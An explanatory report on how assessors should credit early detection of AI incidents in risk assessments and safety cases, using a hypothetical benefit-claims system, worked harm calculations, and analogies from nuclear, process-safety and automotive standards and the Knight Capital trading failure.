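# Crediting early detection of AI incidents in risk assessments and safety cases

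## What it means to credit detection

To judge whether an AI system is safe enough to run, an assessor estimates how often it will fail and how much harm the failures will do. The operator may argue that the estimate should be lower because people or software will detect failures early and contain them before they do much damage. The assessor must then decide whether this claim justifies a lower estimate, and how much lower. A reduction in estimated risk claimed on these grounds is called *detection credit*.

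The word "credit" in this sense comes from older branches of safety engineering. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), sent to holders of reactor licences, discusses the "crediting" of operator actions in place of automatic ones. According to GlobalSpec's catalogue of standards, the American nuclear standard ANS-58.8 sets time tests that a human action must pass before a safety analysis may take credit for it. An action that fails the tests gets no credit in the analysis, even if it might help in a real accident.

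A claim about early detection is first used in a *risk assessment*, the work of identifying what could go wrong, estimating the risk and comparing it with the level that the people responsible will tolerate. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, so crediting detection means lowering the estimate of one or the other. The claim is then used in the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. This definition closely follows BSI's *safety case* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body. An acceptably safe system still carries some risk, and detection credit is one way to argue that the remaining risk is small enough. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and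 Safety Case Report* (2024), quotes a definition under which the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". A bare claim that somebody will notice an incident is comprehensible, but not yet compelling or valid.

Feakins and colleagues also write that safety engineers eliminate a hazard if they can, and only then reduce the likelihood or severity of what remains. An operator who could catch bad updates by testing them before release, but proposes a monitor instead, has skipped the first step.

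Detection matters a great deal for AI systems because it is often hard to show that they are unlikely to fail. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators observed that no method existed for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component. They advised developers to consider instead whether the consequences of failure are tolerable, or whether another independent system can manage them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats incident response as necessary "particularly when prevention is difficult", and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) puts prompt response and containment first for harms that occur often and spread fast. Yet *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among its unsettled questions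 how to account for controls that lack sustained evidence from deployment. The operators with the strongest reason to seek credit for detection may well have the least operating history to support it.

### From onset to recovery

An *incident* is an episode in which an AI system fails, misbehaves or is misused in a way that causes harm or could cause it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the OECD and EU AI Act definitions rest mainly on realised harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes events that nearly caused harm. The wider definition works much better for judging detection, because a record limited to episodes that caused harm would leave out every incident that staff caught in time and show only the monitor's failures.

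*Onset* is the moment the failure or misuse begins, whether or not anyone knows of it. A first signal, such as a shifted statistic or a complaint, comes some time later. It does not have to come from an automated monitor. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of production incidents.

*Detection* is the moment when a person or mechanism able to start a response recognises the incident. An alert that sits unread, or that an analyst dismisses as noise, is a signal but not detection. A complaint to a call centre becomes detection only when it reaches someone who understands what it means and can act on it.

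A person or an automatic rule then decides whether to switch the system off, restore an earlier version or wait for more evidence. *Containment* is the moment the incident stops causing new harm, and it can come well after the switch-off. If an operator stops an AI agent at noon, jobs it scheduled may still run at one o'clock. In critical infrastructure, one failure can set off another, and according to *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in such settings, delayed or poorly coordinated intervention can allow these cascades to continue. Recovery comes last, when staff repair what harm they can and return the service to normal.

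OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a real sequence of this kind for the company's own training runs and evaluations. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible concerns to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system finds concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

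That last rule is good from an assessor's point of view because doubt leads to a pause. But both half-hours are targets rather than measurements, and the first begins only when the concern surfaces. An assessor would also need to know the time from onset to that point, which neither half-hour includes.

The credit depends on four intervals:

| Interval | Starts at | Ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Onset | Detection |
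| Response time | Detection | Containment |
| Exposure time (detection delay plus response time) | Onset | Containment |
| Time to harm | Onset | The point where harm passes the level the assessment tolerates |

An assessor cannot always fill in these rows from incident reports. The European Commission's reporting template has fields for a start date, a detection date and an end date, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it does not formally define them. The "end" could be the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. An assessor who calculates exposure time from such a report could be wrong by the full time between those two days.

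*Detection coverage* is the share of incidents of a stated kind that the credited monitoring detects. The kind must be stated because a monitor that catches nearly every sudden failure may catch almost no slow ones.

### Why detection alone prevents nothing

If a monitor recognises every incident within a minute but the only person who can stop the system is on holiday, the harm is the same as with no monitor. Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis, a simplified method, to identify the independent safeguards between one cause and one consequence. In *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, Dowell writes that such a safeguard must "Detect, Decide, Deflect", with an exception for passive barriers such as a dike, which work without detecting anything. Credit belongs to the whole chain, and a monitor with no response behind it provides only the detection.

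The human response is usually the uncertain part of crediting detection. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* contrasts a relief valve, which acts by itself, with an operator's response to an alarm, which is manual and open to human error, and reports that many practitioners struggle to decide how much credit to give the alarm. Practitioners attach conditions to that credit. For example, slides from Purdue University require the alarm location to be permanently staffed. AI may make the human response even weaker. The three nuclear regulators describe how a person watching a system that usually works can come to trust it completely, stop monitoring it, and so no longer be an effective backup.

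Even a prompt and competent response fails to keep harm within the tolerated level if containment comes after the time to harm has run out, though it may still spare later victims. The regulators expect time to become a tighter constraint as AI systems take over decisions from people, because people may then have less time to respond to faults. For the most autonomous and safety-significant uses, they doubt that a human could always verify an output within a reasonable time before the system acts on it.

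Some outcomes leave no time for a useful response once they occur. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's criteria for the dangers it tracks, which include outcomes whose severe harms are immediate or that no feasible measure can remedy. Detecting such an outcome after it occurs earns no credit, and only detecting a signal earlier in the chain of events could.

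### Precursors and incidents under way

A *precursor* is a condition that exists before onset and makes an incident more likely, such as a flawed update in a test environment or a change in incoming data that nobody has prepared the system for. If staff detect a precursor and act on it, they prevent the incident, so the credit lowers the probability of harm. If they detect an incident already under way, they can only limit further harm, so the credit lowers severity. An operator who claims both credits for one monitor needs separate evidence for each.

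Process safety defines prevention somewhat differently. *Guidelines for Initiating Events and Independent Protection Layers*, a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), separates safeguards that stop a chain of events before an incident from those that minimise the impact once an incident has occurred. Its example of a preventive safeguard is one that shuts off the pump when the level in a tank is high. In this report's terms, the high level means an incident is already under way, and the safeguard contains it within the time to harm. An assessor who borrows a figure for "prevention" from the chemical industry should check which meaning it has.

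Claims about precursors also have less shared experience to support them. Mature high-risk industries formally monitor near misses as part of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. So for now, evidence that a given precursor comes before a given kind of incident will mostly have to come from the operator's own records.

### An example: benefit claims

In a hypothetical case, an AI system decides 300 benefit claims an hour, day and night. It normally refuses 1% of them wrongly. Twice a year, a faulty update raises that share to 3%, adding 6 wrongful refusals an hour. Staff can correct up to 30 extra refusals before payments fall due. Beyond that number, people go without money they are entitled to, and the harm exceeds the level the assessment tolerates.

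At present, a monthly audit finds the fault an average of 360 hours after onset. The operator has added a monitor and claims that it detects 90% of such faults in 2 hours and that staff contain them in another hour. The operator asks the assessor to lower the estimated risk accordingly.

Onset here is the moment the faulty update starts deciding claims. The monitor checks decisions the system has already made, so it detects an incident under way and cannot prevent one. A test that rejected the update before release would have detected a precursor, but the operator has not claimed to detect precursors. The credit also does not cover the 1% of claims that the system wrongly refuses in normal operation, which the assessor has to judge as a separate risk.

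The operator claims 90% detection coverage, a 2-hour detection delay and a 1-hour response time, but has not yet demonstrated any of them. It has not said whether it can contain a fault within an hour at three in the morning, when the system is still deciding claims at the usual rate. Faults that the monitor misses will still go undetected until the audit.

Before allowing any credit, the assessor has to answer these questions:

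1. How much time passes between onset and the point where harm exceeds the tolerated level?
2. How much harm does earlier detection prevent, once the estimate includes the incidents that the monitor misses?
3. What shows that the monitor detects these faults, and how soon? One source of evidence is a *seeded-fault test*, in which testers deliberately introduce known failures to see whether, and when, anyone or anything detects them.
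4. How long do staff really take to contain an incident, at the worst hour as well as the best?
5. Which conditions must detection and response meet to earn credit, and how much may they earn? A *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several safeguards, or a system and its safeguard, together, could cancel the credit just when the operator needs it.
6. How long have recorded AI incidents gone undetected, and do the operator's figures look plausible beside them?
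7. What credit is defensible when the record holds only a few failures, as it must for a fault that occurs twice a year?
8. How should the operator write the credit into the safety case, which *defeaters* (reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient) must it answer, and what later change would void the credit?
9. How much detection credit does the evidence now available support?

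## How much time there is before harm is done

An assessor should work out the time to harm before looking at the monitor's figures. Someone who already knows that the monitor and the staff together need three hours will find it easy to conclude that three hours is soon enough. The time to harm depends on what the AI system does, how fast it does it and whom it affects, and would be the same without a monitor.

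### Setting the time to harm

Estimating the time before harm is done takes four steps: naming the harm, setting the level that the assessment tolerates, describing how the harm grows after onset, and using that description to find when it passes the tolerated level.

The time to harm depends on which event counts as the harm. In the benefits example, it could be a wrongful refusal, a missed payment or an eviction months later. If a single extra refusal were intolerable, the time to harm would be about ten minutes, because the faulty update produces 6 an hour. If only evictions counted, it might be weeks, and the monthly audit would start to look adequate. The assessment counts missed payments, since a refusal that staff reverse before payday does the claimant fairly little harm.

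The tolerated level is 30 extra refusals, the most that staff can correct before payments fall due. Staff can correct that many only if staffing is normal and they can pick out the wrongly refused claimants from everyone the system refused during the fault. If staff sickness cut the tolerated level to 15, the time to harm would halve to 2.5 hours, and the operator's claimed 3 hours would be too long.

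The extra refusals accumulate at a constant 6 an hour, so they reach 30, the point at which harm is done, after 5 hours. Detection and response must both be finished by then. The claimed 2 hours for detection and 1 for response would leave 2 hours to spare, but the monthly audit comes far too late.

Staff need the spare hours because 5 hours is an average. If the extra refusals arrive at random, at around 6 an hour, a fault that staff contain at 5 hours has about a 45% chance of having produced more than 30 of them. That chance falls to about 10% if staff contain the fault at 4 hours, and to about 0.3% if they contain it at 3 hours.

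### Deadlines in process plants and cars

Safety engineers have long worked with deadlines of this kind. The process industries use the term *process safety time*, from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. *The Importance of Time*, an engineer's blog post published by the chip maker Analog Devices, quotes the definition in part 4 of the standard. The period starts with a failure that could lead to a hazardous event and ends at "the time by which action has to be completed" to prevent that event. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, cites part 2 and instead ends the period at the hazardous event itself, assuming no safety function acts.

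The two definitions give different amounts of time when a response is slow to take effect. Suppose a vessel keeps heating for ten minutes after an operator turns on the cooling. Turning it on one minute before the vessel reaches its limit is too late. The first definition already allows for those ten minutes, but under the second the assessor has to subtract them. Under the second, the assessor also has to subtract any time that an AI agent's scheduled jobs keep running after the agent is switched off.

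Engineers also measure the time to harm from different starting points. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note for a group within the Institute of Measurement and Control, measures it from when the process reaches the point that triggers the safety function, because nobody may be able to tell when the original failure happened. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, keeps the whole period and splits it into the time to reach the trigger and the time left to respond. In the benefits example, the time to harm is 5 hours from onset but 3 hours from detection. If an assessor received the 3-hour figure and subtracted the detection delay again, only 1 hour would remain for the response. Comparing the response time with the full 5 hours would instead overstate the time available by 2 hours. Some practitioners want a different term. On Kenexis'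 *Functional Safety Podcast*, a speaker who is helping to draft a document in this field calls the definition only partly helpful for setting response times and describes a new term, "maximum equipment response time".

The deadline has to be met in the worst case, wherever the clock starts. For a fault found by a periodic self-test, Analog Devices says that the interval between tests plus the time to reach a safe state must be shorter than the process safety time, since the fault may arise just after a test. Suppose the benefits monitor ran every 4 hours. Faults would go undetected for 2 hours on average, so the operator could report an average detection delay of 2 hours. But a fault that arose just after a check would go undetected for 4 hours, and 1 hour for containment would use up the rest of the 5 hours available. The same post quotes IEC 61784-3, a standard for industrial networks,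 under which measurements can serve only as "a plausibility check of the worst-case calculation".

Custom partly determines how much margin to leave. Dearden reports a rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond within half the process safety time, which he calls somewhat arbitrary. He calculates that this allows the response to slow by 10% of its original time every year for ten years. He prefers to base the margin on how the particular equipment slows down, such as when deposits make a valve stick, and then check the measured times at each periodic test. Monitoring of AI systems can also slow down, for instance when alerts pile up or experienced staff leave. The operator's claimed 3 hours could grow by two-thirds before reaching the full 5 hours.

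Carmakers use the *fault-tolerant time interval* from ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard's definition as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The vehicle's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react to it within that time. *ISO26262*, from the personal blog nvdungx, explains that the fault detection time interval and the fault reaction time interval add up to the fault handling time interval, which must be shorter than the fault-tolerant time interval. In the terms used for AI incidents, exposure time must be shorter than time to harm.

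The automotive deadline is stricter than the one in the benefits example because its definition includes the words "minimum" and "possible". "Minimum" means that the deadline is based on the fastest case rather than the average, and "possible" means that it ends when a hazardous event could occur, whether or not anyone gets hurt. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) notes that a hazard does not always lead to an accident, because people may not be exposed to it or may be able to control the outcome. Under the automotive definition, the deadline for the benefits system would be based on the worst credible update. If that update added 12 wrongful refusals an hour instead of 6, the deadline would be 2.5 hours.

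*A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 calls for engineers to identify the fault tolerant time interval and divide it up, but gives very little guidance on how. In nvdungx's example of a dashboard that displays the wrong speed, the error takes about 0.02 seconds to reach the screen, and the driver takes about 0.5 seconds to read it and brake suddenly. Nearly all of that 0.52-second interval is an assumption about the driver. Jones and colleagues also find that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but use subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as distance, speed and visibility. Engineers would introduce a fault, time how long the score takes to pass a set threshold, and use the shortest time they find. The operator of the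 benefits system could do something similar by running known bad updates on a copy of the system, with past claims as input, and measuring the time until the thirtieth extra refusal.

An assessor who borrows any of these terms should also cite the edition. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, its second, replaced the 2011 edition. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), part 1 of the process-sector standard IEC 61511, implements the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) is a later consolidated version of that part, edition 2.1.

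### Four ways harm can grow

Harm does not always rise in a straight line, and the shape of its growth decides what detection can achieve.

| Shape | Time to harm | What detection can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate and irreversible | None after onset | Nothing for that harm, unless someone detects a precursor or a check holds the output back |
| Steady accumulation | The tolerated level divided by the rate | Each hour saved prevents the same amount of harm |
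| Accelerating spread | Depends heavily on the growth rate | Early containment prevents most of the harm, but early signals are faint |
| Delayed step | Ends when a demand arrives, often on an unknown date | Prevents all the harm before the demand and none of it afterwards |

If the benefits system sent a claimant's new address to a violent former partner, the harm would be immediate. A monitor that checks letters only after they are sent could get no credit for protecting that claimant. The operator could hold every letter in a queue for an hour, which would give a monitor some time to check it before it is sent.

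Robot designers create time in a similar way. Analog Devices describes a robot that works without a cage and must stop before an approaching person can reach it. To calculate how far away a laser scanner must detect the person, engineers use an assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, the robot's own speed, its braking time and the delay in the safety function. Ignoring the robot's own movement, each extra 1.6 metres of detection distance gives the robot one more second to stop.

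### Fast accumulation at Knight Capital

In the benefits example, harm accumulates slowly enough for people to step in. At Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, it accumulated too quickly for that on 1 August 2012. The faulty software was a conventional order router with no AI in it, but the episode is useful because investigators quantified it.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out its findings in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had installed new code in the router, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers, which still held an obsolete routine. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that stopped this routine once a customer's order was complete. When customer orders triggered the routine on 1 August, it kept sending orders to the market regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. In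 about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades. This left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short, on which it eventually lost more than $460 million.

How long Knight had before harm was done depends on which harm is meant. The account that collected these trades had a position limit of $2 million. The unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, and at that rate the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Measured by money lost, the harm averaged about $10 million a minute, although Knight realised the loss later and nobody can say how much each minute cost. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million through a different error in October 2011. If that was the most it could tolerate, the time to harm at the average rate was about 44 seconds.

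Neither figure leaves time for a person to understand the problem and stop the router. An automatic block could have acted in time, but Knight had not connected the account's limit to anything that could stop orders. The SEC found that senior staff saw large positions building up at the market open, on a screen that raised no alerts and did not display the limits. Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old routine on those as well. An assessor who assumes that harm grows at a constant rate should therefore ask whether a mistaken response could make it grow faster.

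Knight had far more time to act before the incident began than afterward, when it had to be stopped within seconds. From about 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error in the old routine. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. A person who read one and understood it would have had well over an hour to prevent the incident.

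### Accelerating spread

Now suppose that a fault starts with one wrong record and that the number of wrong records doubles every hour, because other systems copy them and pass them on. The total passes 30 just before the fifth hour, so the time to harm is almost the same as in the benefits example. Very little else is the same:

| Hours after onset | Steady, 6 an hour | Doubling every hour from 1 |
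|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 8 |
| 5 | 30 | 32 |
| 6 | 36 | 64 |
| 10 | 60 | 1,024 |

At 3 hours the doubling fault has done less than half the damage of the steady one, so a monitor that counts errors has fewer to detect. By 10 hours it has done 17 times as much damage as the steady fault. Doubling the tolerated level from 30 to 60 would give the steady case another 5 hours and the doubling case only 1. Partial containment, in which staff correct half of the wrong records while the copying continues, also gains only one hour.

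The estimate is also sensitive to the doubling time. If the number doubled every half hour, the time to harm would fall to about 2.5 hours, and an operator may have no good way to know the doubling time until something has spread. A defensible assessment would assume the fastest growth that the connected systems allow and favour cutting the connections before diagnosing the problem.

### Errors that wait for a demand

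Some faults do no harm until the faulty part is needed. nvdungx gives the example of a broken turn signal, which may endanger nobody until the driver changes lanes. Similarly, if in May an AI system deleted the markers that entitle people to a winter fuel payment, no one would lose any money until the payments fell due in November.

Staff could still prevent all the harm if they found the error as late as October, but nothing in those six months would necessarily alert them to it. A monitor for complaints or unusual refusals would detect nothing before November, so its detection delay would be as long as the time to harm. To find the error earlier, somebody has to check the records against what they should contain.

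It is usually unknown when a backup system will be needed, so the shortest time to harm is close to zero, since an emergency could come the day after a fault. An assessor can still estimate how long the fault is likely to stay hidden. Analog Devices explains that a fault which only a periodic test can reveal lasts, on average, half the interval between tests. With a monthly test and one emergency a year, there is roughly a 1 in 24 chance that an emergency happens before the test finds a given hidden fault. Testing more often reduces that chance, but responding faster to the emergency does not.

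In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a conference paper on nuclear plants, Bye (2026) applies this concern to AI. Engineers who use AI away from the live controls, for instance to plan maintenance, have more time to think through its output, so human oversight should be easier. But maintenance can leave hidden failures that affect safety once the plant is running. Bye reports that many analysts are discussing whether such failures will become more dominant. One possible reason is that AI-assisted plant designs may rest on false assumptions.

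### Autonomy and the time to intervene

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, sort uses of AI by how much autonomy the system has and how much its failure would matter. The two scales give four regions:

| | AI informs or assists people | AI operates with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three: people can check an output before anyone acts on it | Region four: people may be unable to check an output in reasonable time |
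| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region one: more flexibility in deployment | Region two: possibly less time for people to intervene |

The time people have to act tends to shrink from left to right. The regulators place AI-optimised control and protection algorithms in region four, where they conclude that either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to limit the damage when it fails. A person watching a screen would rarely be a robust enough safeguard.

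The model shows where to expect a short time to harm, but the regulators do not claim that it quantifies the risk. The benefits system would be on the right of the table because it decides claims before anyone checks them, yet it leaves 5 hours before harm is done. A trading system with similar autonomy might leave less than one second. An assessor still has to go through the four steps for the particular system.

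Even the label "little or no effect" needs to be applied with care. The regulators describe an AI system that analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbines and recommends less maintenance. The turbines then shut down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown can lead to a reactor shutdown, so the reactor's safety systems have to act more often than they should. If one of those systems has a hidden fault, the extra demands also shorten the time until that fault matters.

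In region three, ample time can mislead. This region includes AI that helps to design or maintain safety systems, whose output engineers may have weeks to review. But the regulators warn that an undetected error could still significantly affect safety, and they call for a robust verification process for any output. Those weeks help only if the reviewers would recognise the error. If an AI system leaves a pump out of January's inspection plan and an engineer approves the plan, the time before harm has already started, and it could end on the first day the plant needs the pump.

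## Calculating how much harm earlier detection prevents

Detection is useful if a monitor and the people who respond to it can contain an incident before it causes harm. To calculate how much harm detection prevents, an assessor has to estimate the harm that remains across all incidents, including those the monitor misses.

### Expected yearly harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the product of three terms: how often something triggers a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the whole sequence follows, and the size of the resulting harm. Harm from an incident already under way grows until containment. An assessor can therefore combine the last two terms into the average harm an incident has done by the time someone contains it:

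Expected yearly harm = incidents per year × expected harm at containment

The calculation gives an amount of harm per year, which an assessor can compare with a yearly limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends stating such limits as probability times severity per unit of time.

A monitor splits the incidents into two groups. Staff contain the detected ones fairly soon, while the missed ones continue until something else reveals them. The expected harm at containment is the average of the two groups, weighted by detection coverage:

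Expected harm at containment = coverage × average harm when detected + (1 − coverage) × average harm when missed

In the benefits example, a fault that only the monthly audit can find lasts an average of 360 hours and produces 6 extra refusals an hour, or 2,160 in total. (This leaves out the time needed to contain the fault after the audit, but an extra hour would add only 6 refusals.) The operator claims that, with the monitor, staff contain 90% of faults after 3 hours, when each has produced 18 extra refusals. The other 10% still last until the audit. The expected harm per fault with the monitor is therefore 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 2,160, or about 232 extra refusals.

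With two faults a year, the yearly figure falls from 4,320 to 464, a reduction of 89%. On these numbers, the operator could claim at most that reduction as detection credit, and only if tests support the claimed coverage and times.

### Why missed incidents matter most

Missed faults account for 216 of the 232 refusals, or 93% of the harm that remains. Improving the monitor's speed therefore achieves very little:

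| Arrangement | Expected extra refusals per fault |
|---|---|
| Monthly audit only | 2,160 |
| Monitor as claimed: 90% coverage, 2 hours to detect, 1 hour to contain | 232 |
| Same monitor, detection delay halved to 1 hour | 227 |
| Same coverage, with instant detection and containment | 216 |
| Monitor as claimed, but with 95% coverage | 125 |
| Monitor as claimed, with the audit twice as often | 124 |

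At 90% coverage, faster detection can reduce the harm by at most a factor of ten, because one fault in ten still runs until the audit. An extra percentage point of coverage prevents about 21 refusals per fault, compared with about 5 for cutting an hour from the detection delay.

Doubling the audit frequency helps as much as halving the number of missed faults, and might be cheaper. But if the operator cut the audit to once a quarter to fund the monitor, missed faults would last 1,080 hours on average, and the expected harm would rise from 232 refusals to 664. An assessor who credits the monitor should therefore make the audit a condition of the credit.

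Uncertainty about coverage also matters more than uncertainty about speed. Expected harm could be anywhere from 446 refusals to 125 if coverage is between 80% and 95%, but only from 227 to 243 if the detection delay is between 1 and 4 hours. For this reason, Murray and colleagues give every parameter a range, run simulations across the ranges, and suggest using the results to decide where more evidence would help most. Here, the operator should spend its testing budget on finding out what the monitor misses.

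These figures count wrongful refusals, but the assessment is about missed payments. A fault contained at 18 refusals, well below the tolerated 30, should cause no missed payments, so nearly all the remaining harm comes from faults that early detection misses. Detecting faults in 1 hour instead of 2 would increase the safety margin but prevent almost no additional harm.

The total in any one year can also be far from the yearly average of 464 extra refusals. Suppose there are exactly two faults each year and the monitor has an independent 10% chance of missing each one. In 81% of years it detects both, and they produce about 36 extra refusals in total. In 18% of years it misses one, and the total is about 2,178. In 1% of years it misses both, and the total is about 4,320.

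Whether this is acceptable depends on the form of the limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* also allows a limit on the probability of a described scenario. If the limit were a 5% chance per year of any fault producing more than 30 extra refusals, the operator would fail it even with an 89% reduction in expected harm, because the chance of missing at least one fault is 19%.

An average can be small even when a severe outcome is possible. Srivastava (2026) therefore also asks for a "stressed loss", the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems that has not yet been validated empirically. Calculating this loss doesn't require estimating the scenario's probability. For the benefits system, the scenario could be a fault that begins just after an audit and escapes the monitor. That one fault would cause 4,320 extra refusals in the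 720 hours before the next audit.

### When the average delay misleads

The operator's claim uses a single exposure time of 3 hours for detected faults. Real exposure times vary, and some may be very long even if the average is 3 hours. Using the average gives the correct expected harm if harm accumulates steadily, but can badly underestimate it if harm accelerates.

In the earlier example, a fault starts with one wrong record, and the number of wrong records doubles every hour. Suppose staff contain 90% of these incidents in 2 hours and the other 10% in 12 hours, so the mean exposure time is 3 hours. An assessor who uses this mean to calculate the harm gets 8 wrong records. But the 2-hour incidents produce 4 wrong records each and the 12-hour incidents produce 4,096, so the expected harm is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 4,096, or about 413 wrong records. This is more than 50 times the assessor's answer.

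Judging improvements by mean exposure time can also favor the wrong one. If the operator cuts the short incidents from 2 hours to 1, the mean falls by 54 minutes, but the expected harm falls only from 413 records to 411. If the operator instead cuts the long incidents from 12 hours to 11, the mean falls by only 6 minutes, but the expected harm falls by about half, to 208 records. Reporting percentiles would not necessarily help, since the median and the 90th percentile are both 2 hours.

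Harm can't keep doubling forever. If the system held only 1,000 records, the expected harm would be about 104 records, which is still 13 times the figure calculated from the mean. Without such a limit, the expected harm may be infinite. For example, if exposure times followed an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, a mean of 1 hour would give an expected harm of about 3.3 records. But once the mean passed about 1.4 hours, the expected harm would be infinite, because harm would grow faster than long delays became rare.

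So the assessor should calculate the harm for each exposure time and then average the results. This requires the individual times from tests and past incidents, especially the longest ones. If there is a threshold, the long times matter even when harm accumulates at a steady rate. With the same mix of 2-hour and 12-hour exposure times, a faulty benefits update would produce an average of 18 extra refusals, which is below a threshold of 30, but one fault in ten would produce 72.

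### Protective devices that fail silently

Finding a backup device's silent failure earlier makes harm less likely, whereas detecting a faulty benefits update earlier makes the harm smaller. The calculation for the backup device therefore has to start with its average unavailability, which is the share of time it would fail to work if needed.

Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per year, and staff test the device every T years. Since a failure stays hidden for half the interval between tests on average, this gives:

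Average unavailability ≈ λT ÷ 2

If a device fails silently once every ten years on average, λ is 0.1 per year. A yearly test gives an average unavailability of about 5%, and a monthly test gives about 0.4%. With one emergency a year, the device would fail to respond about once in 20 years under yearly testing and once in 240 years under monthly testing.

The formula assumes that λT is small, that every test reveals any hidden failure, that repairs take almost no time, and that emergencies are no more likely when the device has failed. The assumption about tests is often the weakest. Suppose a monthly test can reveal only 80% of hidden failures, and the rest remain until staff replace the device after ten years. The failures the test can't reveal occur at a rate of 0.02 a year and add 0.02 × 10 ÷ 2, or 10 percentage points, to the unavailability. The device would then fail to respond about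 once in ten years, and testing it weekly would hardly reduce that rate.

A monitor is itself a protective device that can fail silently. Suppose the benefits monitor stops receiving data once every two years on average, and nobody notices until the monitor is next tested. With yearly tests, it would not be working about 21% of the time. (The formula gives 25% because it is less accurate at larger values of λT.) If the claimed 90% coverage applies only while the monitor is working, true coverage would be about 71%, and the expected harm per fault would rise from 232 refusals to 643. With monthly tests, the expected harm would be about 272 refusals.

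### Detection ratings

Many industries score risks instead of calculating them. The most common method that scores detection is *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways a product or process could fail. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) describes the traditional version, in which the team rates each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect. The team multiplies the ratings to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000, then deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

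Multiplying the three ratings gives detection the same weight as severity. In Barsalou's example, a life-threatening failure rated 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection scores 120. A failure that customers would hardly notice, rated 2, 6 and 10, also scores 120. Quality Digest (2020) gives a similar example, but adds that the older method already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total score.

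Multiplying the ratings is also mathematically doubtful because they are ordinal, meaning they rank failures but do not measure the distance between them. If an occurrence rating of 2 stands for one failure in a million and a rating of 4 for one in 10,000, moving from 2 to 4 doubles the risk priority number even though the failure becomes 100 times as frequent. Srivastava's method prohibits multiplying ordinal ratings for any purpose.

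An assessor who expressed detection credit this way would get a number with no clear meaning. If the benefits monitor improved the detection rating from 8 to 2, the score would fall by a factor of four, whether the missed faults ran for two days or two months.

The American automotive industry group AIAG (2019) announced a joint handbook with VDA, its German counterpart. The handbook replaces the risk priority number with a rating called *Action Priority*, according to VDA QMC's summary, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023). Teams look up the three ratings in a table, which gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection, to get a priority of high, medium or low. Barsalou's life-threatening failure gets a high priority, and the barely noticeable one gets a low priority.

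Action Priority solves the problem of equal weights, but it does not help much with detection credit. Barsalou points out that it ranks what to do next and does not measure the level of risk. A high priority means that the team must improve something or record a strong justification for leaving it alone. If a change lowers the priority from high to medium, an assessor still cannot tell how much harm the change prevents.

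The detection rating also usually refers to checks made before release rather than monitoring in use. A correction sheet from AIAG (2020) describes one of the ratings for product design by how well proven the test method is and whether the test comes early enough in development. Quality Digest likewise discusses catching defects before shipment. In the benefits example, a test before release could get a good rating of this kind, but the monitor could not.

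The 2019 handbook covers monitoring during use in a supplement on monitoring and system response. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another automotive standard, includes a version of this supplement with criteria for rating frequency and monitoring. According to documentation from the engineering software company Ansys, when monitoring is rated 1, the best rating, the analysis uses the severity of the effect that remains after the system responds, so the credit for monitoring appears as lower severity.

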